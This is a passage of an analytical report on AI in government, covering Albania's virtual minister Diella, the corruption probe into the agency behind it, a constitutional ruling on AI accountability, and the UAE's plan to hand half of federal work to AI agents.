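### The agency that runs Diella

In December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI. The eight included the agency's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

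The prosecutors believe that senior officials rigged AKSHI's tenders in favour of a criminal group and took bribes, including cash in wine boxes. They also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in August 2025. He says his captors put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. His account appears in 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered the seizure of over €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

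No court has convicted anyone over these accusations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges in August 2026, but that prosecutors had not yet indicted them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and by September 2026 there was no sign that anyone had misused Diella.

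The case is still a problem for Rama's argument, because the people who write the software, feed it data and maintain it have relatives they might favour. Kayser-Bril had warned about this before the arrests. Rigging tenders by hand is risky, because several officials have to cooperate and any of them may talk. Software that nobody can inspect could remove much of that risk. Suppose it scores each bid out of 100, and someone with access to the code gives certain firms three extra points for "reliability". Those firms would win most close contests, no single result would look odd, and the officials who signed the contracts might believe that the best bid had won.

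This is a danger of secret software more than of AI in general. If losing bidders and prosecutors could see every score and every change to the code, cheating might become harder than it is now. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but hasn't fully explained how it will oversee tenders. The data would need checking as well. An analyst in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* pointed out that much depends on how people enter the bidders' documents. Even an untampered program would rank a firm too highly if a clerk had recorded bridges that the firm never built.

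Dr Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in Alfapress's account of *New York Times* reporting, gives the government some credit for not interfering in the investigation. That credit is fair, but the best evidence in this affair that Albania is fighting corruption comes from human prosecutors investigating the agency behind the AI.

### Who answers for an AI minister

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry, and that Diella didn't meet the requirements for a minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later.

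The court mostly decided that it couldn't hear the case. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the members had asked for a type of review that applies only to general rules, whereas these provisions concern one person, the prime minister. The court might have considered whether the president had taken over somebody else's powers, but the members couldn't bring that complaint because their group had no power of its own at stake. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court therefore did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

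Rama won the case, but the court's reasoning undermined Diella's title of minister. The court found nothing in the decrees to show that Diella had become a member of the cabinet. It described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The rules on who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it.

The judges then went beyond the case to set out how public bodies may use AI. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Its use needs a clear legal basis and human oversight, and it must be possible to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that responsibility for anything done through an AI always stays with the public body or official who holds the legal power.

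On this view, Diella could rank the bids for a bridge, but an official would have to award the contract. If the software had ignored a losing firm's valid safety certificate, the firm could hold the contracting authority to account. The decree makes Rama responsible for whether Diella exists and works, but not for each of its decisions. The government never named one person who would be legally responsible for those decisions. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that there should be a named person.

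The court's answer is sensible but may be hard on the official, who would be responsible for a mistake in code that she didn't write and perhaps couldn't read. She could reject the software's choice, but in a country worried about corruption, she would have to justify overruling the "incorruptible" minister in favour of another firm. Signing would be safer for her, and Diella would then be deciding in practice. To avoid this, the official would need the time and information to check the ranking, and some protection if she disagreed with it for good reasons.

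### The actress and the public

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, a well-known Albanian actress. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that she had agreed to their use for the assistant on e-Albania, under a contract that expired at the end of 2025. She learned from the television news that they were being used for a minister.

In early 2026 she sued the government. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she is asking for €1 million and that strangers, some of whom believe she is in the government, harass her online and in the street. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the main case to continue. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd and welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

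The lawsuit is about consent to the use of a person's image, not consent to rule by AI. But the confusion on the street suggests that a human face can mislead people about who is responsible. Kristaqi describes Diella as an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. People who dislike a tender result could get angry with Diella, or with Bisha, instead of the officials who signed it.

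There is little evidence of what Albanians think of Diella. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* quotes social media users who predicted that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania and that the stealing would continue. A few comments aren't a poll, and the writers may have been joking, but they make the serious point that the people around Diella will stay the same. Transitions, a magazine on central and eastern Europe, criticises the lack of transparency about how Albania builds and manages Diella and a fast-growing surveillance system. The millions of interactions on e-Albania don't show that the public approves of an AI minister, since people who need a certificate may use the chatbot even if they find its ministerial title ridiculous.

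### Half of a government

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the move to AI agents at a cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes him describing AI as an "executive partner" of the government, able to carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce implementing it.

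In May the cabinet approved the first group of services to convert, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Each ministry or federal body had to form a team under its own minister or head, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Al Gergawi then divided the programme into five parts: training, technology, internal operations, strategy and public services. The government wants to train all 80,000 federal employees, and he said AI would let them do the work of 800,000.

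On 25 November 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, where all federal bodies can build and run their agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that a first group of Emirati and international partners joined FedAI two days later to supply models and other tools.

### How to count half

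The official announcements give no rule for deciding when the government has converted half of its work. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) comes closest, setting separate targets of 50 per cent for public services and for internal operations such as human resources, finance, procurement and audit, but it gives no method for counting "sectors".

The share of a ministry's work that agents do depends heavily on whether services or applications are counted. Suppose a ministry with ten services receives 100,000 applications a year, 90,000 of them for passports. If agents took over the five least popular services, which receive 2,000 applications in total, the ministry could claim to have converted half of its services while people still handled 98 per cent of the applications. If agents took over only passports, they would handle 90 per cent of the applications but only a tenth of the services.

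It is also unclear how much an agent has to do. In April the aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making". WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the November strategy as targeting a move to models "supported by" AI agents. An agent that collects an applicant's papers and leaves the decision to an official would fit the second description but hardly the first. The looser wording may only be a drafting choice, but it makes the target easier to reach.

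The Emirati ministers who report progress also have a reason to overstate what their AI agents do. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reports that the government assesses ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, and that the teams they lead set targets and choose indicators for measuring efficiency and productivity. Their incentive is the opposite of a Soviet factory manager's, who had reason to understate what his factory could do.

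Some of the other targets are hard to interpret. The strategy promises to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. This would make sense if it meant removing 90 per cent of the errors, so that 20 wrong decisions in 100 became 2, but somebody would first have to measure the present error rate. It couldn't mean 90 per cent more correct decisions if officials already get 80 in 100 right, because that would be 152 in 100. The targets for speed seem to have become more modest. In May, Al Gergawi wanted complex decisions to be ten times faster, a 90 per cent cut in time. The November strategy aims to cut the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half, although the May and November targets don't cover exactly the same work.

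### What is running and who decides

Official statements describe several systems, but most of them are new or still to come. The table adds Albania's for comparison.

| System | What it is for | Stage, by late November 2026 | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella on e-Albania | Helping people obtain documents | In use | Officials remain legally responsible |
| AI for Albanian tenders | Processing and assessing bids | Specifications written | Officials must award the contracts, under the court's ruling |
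| AI assistants at the Emirati Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | The ministry's own work | About 140 running in May 2026 | Staff assign the tasks |
| Cabinet AI Advisor, UAE | Reviewing policies and laws | Unveiled in September 2026 | Ministers receive recommendations |
| FedAI, UAE | Building and running agents on one platform | Approved, with 17 partners | The cabinet sets the strategy |
| Mira, UAE | Letting people deal with the government in ordinary language | Due in March 2027 | Not specified for individual cases |

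The Cabinet AI Advisor comes closest to ruling. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes 32 specialised assistants that analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their effects, compare them with past cabinet decisions and recommend what to do. The system will also monitor how ministries carry out cabinet decisions. Its role is formally advisory, and ministers can ignore it, but a minister whose performance depends on "mastery" of AI tools might hesitate to tell colleagues that the AI is wrong. Nobody outside the cabinet can easily check how often this happens, though a record of how many recommendations ministers rejected, and why, would help.

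Mira will start with services such as work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Renewing a passport for a person who meets every rule requires little judgment, and few people would mind an agent doing it. Refusals matter more, such as when an agent denies a work permit because two documents spell a name differently. The announcements don't list the decisions an agent may take alone, or explain who would hear a complaint.

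Nearly all the information about the programme comes from the government, through WAM or Emirati newspapers that relay officials' statements. It is good evidence of what the government intends and who is in charge, but poor evidence of how well the agents work. The government reports that customer satisfaction with its priority digital services reached 92 per cent, but that figure covers a year in which most of the agents' planned work had not begun. To provide independent evidence, outside experts might judge a sample of the agents' cases again without knowing the original decisions, with the errors published. Until such evidence exists, the Emirates will have shown that they can organise a very large AI programme, but not that it meets the capability condition even for routine work.

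### Many agents under one government

The Emirates' programme distributes work among separate AI agents under a centralised government. One agent might process permits while another checks invoices. They don't need common aims, because any unity in the programme comes from the ministers, who settle conflicts between departments, and the rulers above them.

This also explains how the UAE's programme has so far avoided the fate of OGAS, which the Soviet finance minister was able to resist. In the UAE the president has ordered the change, ministers must lead it in their own departments, and their assessments depend on it. Al Gergawi has also tied employees' promotions to AI training. Officials who resisted openly would hurt their careers. They could still resist quietly, for example by counting a slightly improved web form as an AI agent, which is another reason to want outside checks.

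FedAI may increase central control. It gives all federal bodies a single access point to AI models, the National AI Gateway, and lets them share what they build. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* lists the expected benefits as lower costs and faster introduction of new services. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one ministry's agent misreads one type of birth certificate and three other ministries adopt that agent, a family could have trouble getting a passport, a school place and health care at the same time. Whoever runs the gateway could also watch or cut off a ministry's agents, a power that no single official has over the ministry's human staff.

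Neither country is close to having a centralised AI government. Diella has no authority of its own, and as far as outsiders can tell, the Emirates' government could switch off its agents tomorrow. That could become harder if a ministry no longer employs anyone who can assess a permit by hand, because switching off its agents would then mean closing the office. The plan to train staff instead of replacing them may help, as long as they keep handling some cases themselves.

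### Acceptance without a vote

Albanians can vote Rama out, but they haven't yet had a chance to do so over Diella, because they elected the present parliament in May 2025, four months before the appointment. The next election will only partly show what they think of Diella, since they will also be voting on wages, roads and the rest of Rama's record.

In the Emirates no national election can remove the government, so it is less clear what would count as public acceptance of the AI agents. High satisfaction scores would be evidence of specific support but not of diffuse support. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because someone who loses a permit and says nothing may think the decision was fair, or that complaining is useless or dangerous. Survey answers are open to the same doubt if respondents suspect that officials might read them.

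Most people in the UAE are foreigners, and many can stay only while they have a work permit. They are free to leave, which gives the government some reason to treat them well. But a nurse from Manila whose salary supports a family might put up with a permit system she considers unjust. If she left, it might be because of the system or because a hospital in London had offered her more money.

Acceptance of the agents as administrators is a narrower question and would be easier to study. The government could keep human counters open, with the same waiting times as Mira, and let people choose. What people did after a refusal would be most interesting. If people refused by an agent could safely ask an official to reconsider, and most were content not to, that would be reasonable evidence that they accepted the agents as administrators. It would not be evidence that they accepted an AI as a ruler,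 or that they accepted their current rulers.

On the republican view, the agents might reduce domination by low-level officials. A clerk who can delay a permit until the applicant does him a favour dominates that applicant, and replacing him with an agent that applies the same rule to everyone would end that. But the applicant still has no vote over the people who write the rule, and those people may come to depend less on the clerks. Hume thought even tyrants depended on people's good opinion, but a government whose 80,000 employees could do the work of 800,000 would need it from fewer people.
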